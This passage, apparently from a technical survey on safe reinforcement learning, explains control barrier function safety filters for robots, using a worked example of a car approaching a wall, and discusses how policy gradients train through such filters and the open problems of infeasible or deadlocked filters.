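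However, networks trained on similar data can give similar wrong answers, so the spread between them does not provide the upper bound on the error of L that the safety proof requires. Jeddi and colleagues also tested only discrete actions, so their results do not show how well the method would work with policy gradients.

### Filters based on a model of the dynamics

If engineers know how a robot moves, they can rule out unsafe states directly. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. A filter allows only actions for which

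dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the robot may approach the edge, but more and more slowly. Suppose a controller sets the speed of a car directly, h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second. The car may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. It never reaches the wall.

The filter acts on each action the policy outputs, so the proof does not depend on how gradient steps changed the network or on what data the critics were trained on. Exploration noise does not affect the proof either if it is added before the filter. The proof does assume a correct model, a valid function h and an allowed action in every state the robot reaches.

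Policy gradients can take the filter into account during training. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) estimates the gradient from sampled trajectories of the filtered controller and analyses the effect of errors of at most ε in that estimate. After a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², training reaches parameters that the next update would move by at most 4ε divided by a bound on curvature. Gradient errors therefore limit how closely training can approach a stationary point, where no small permitted change would help, but they do not change the condition that the filter imposes on each action.

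A filter that forbids harm at every step cannot use a budget for average harm. It would keep the delivery robot slow everywhere, at a cost of 8 instead of 4.6. That may be right when the harm is a collision with a person, but it would be far too cautious when the harm is occasional wear on a wheel.

Filters can also fail to find any allowed action, or leave a robot stuck because each safe action cancels its progress. Kushwaha and Biron list both as open problems for barrier methods. When a controller must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition, it is unclear whether any action meets both conditions if the model is uncertain. Kushwaha and Biron say the main obstacle to using either kind of certificate in practice is handling robots that have many state variables or observe only part of their surroundings.
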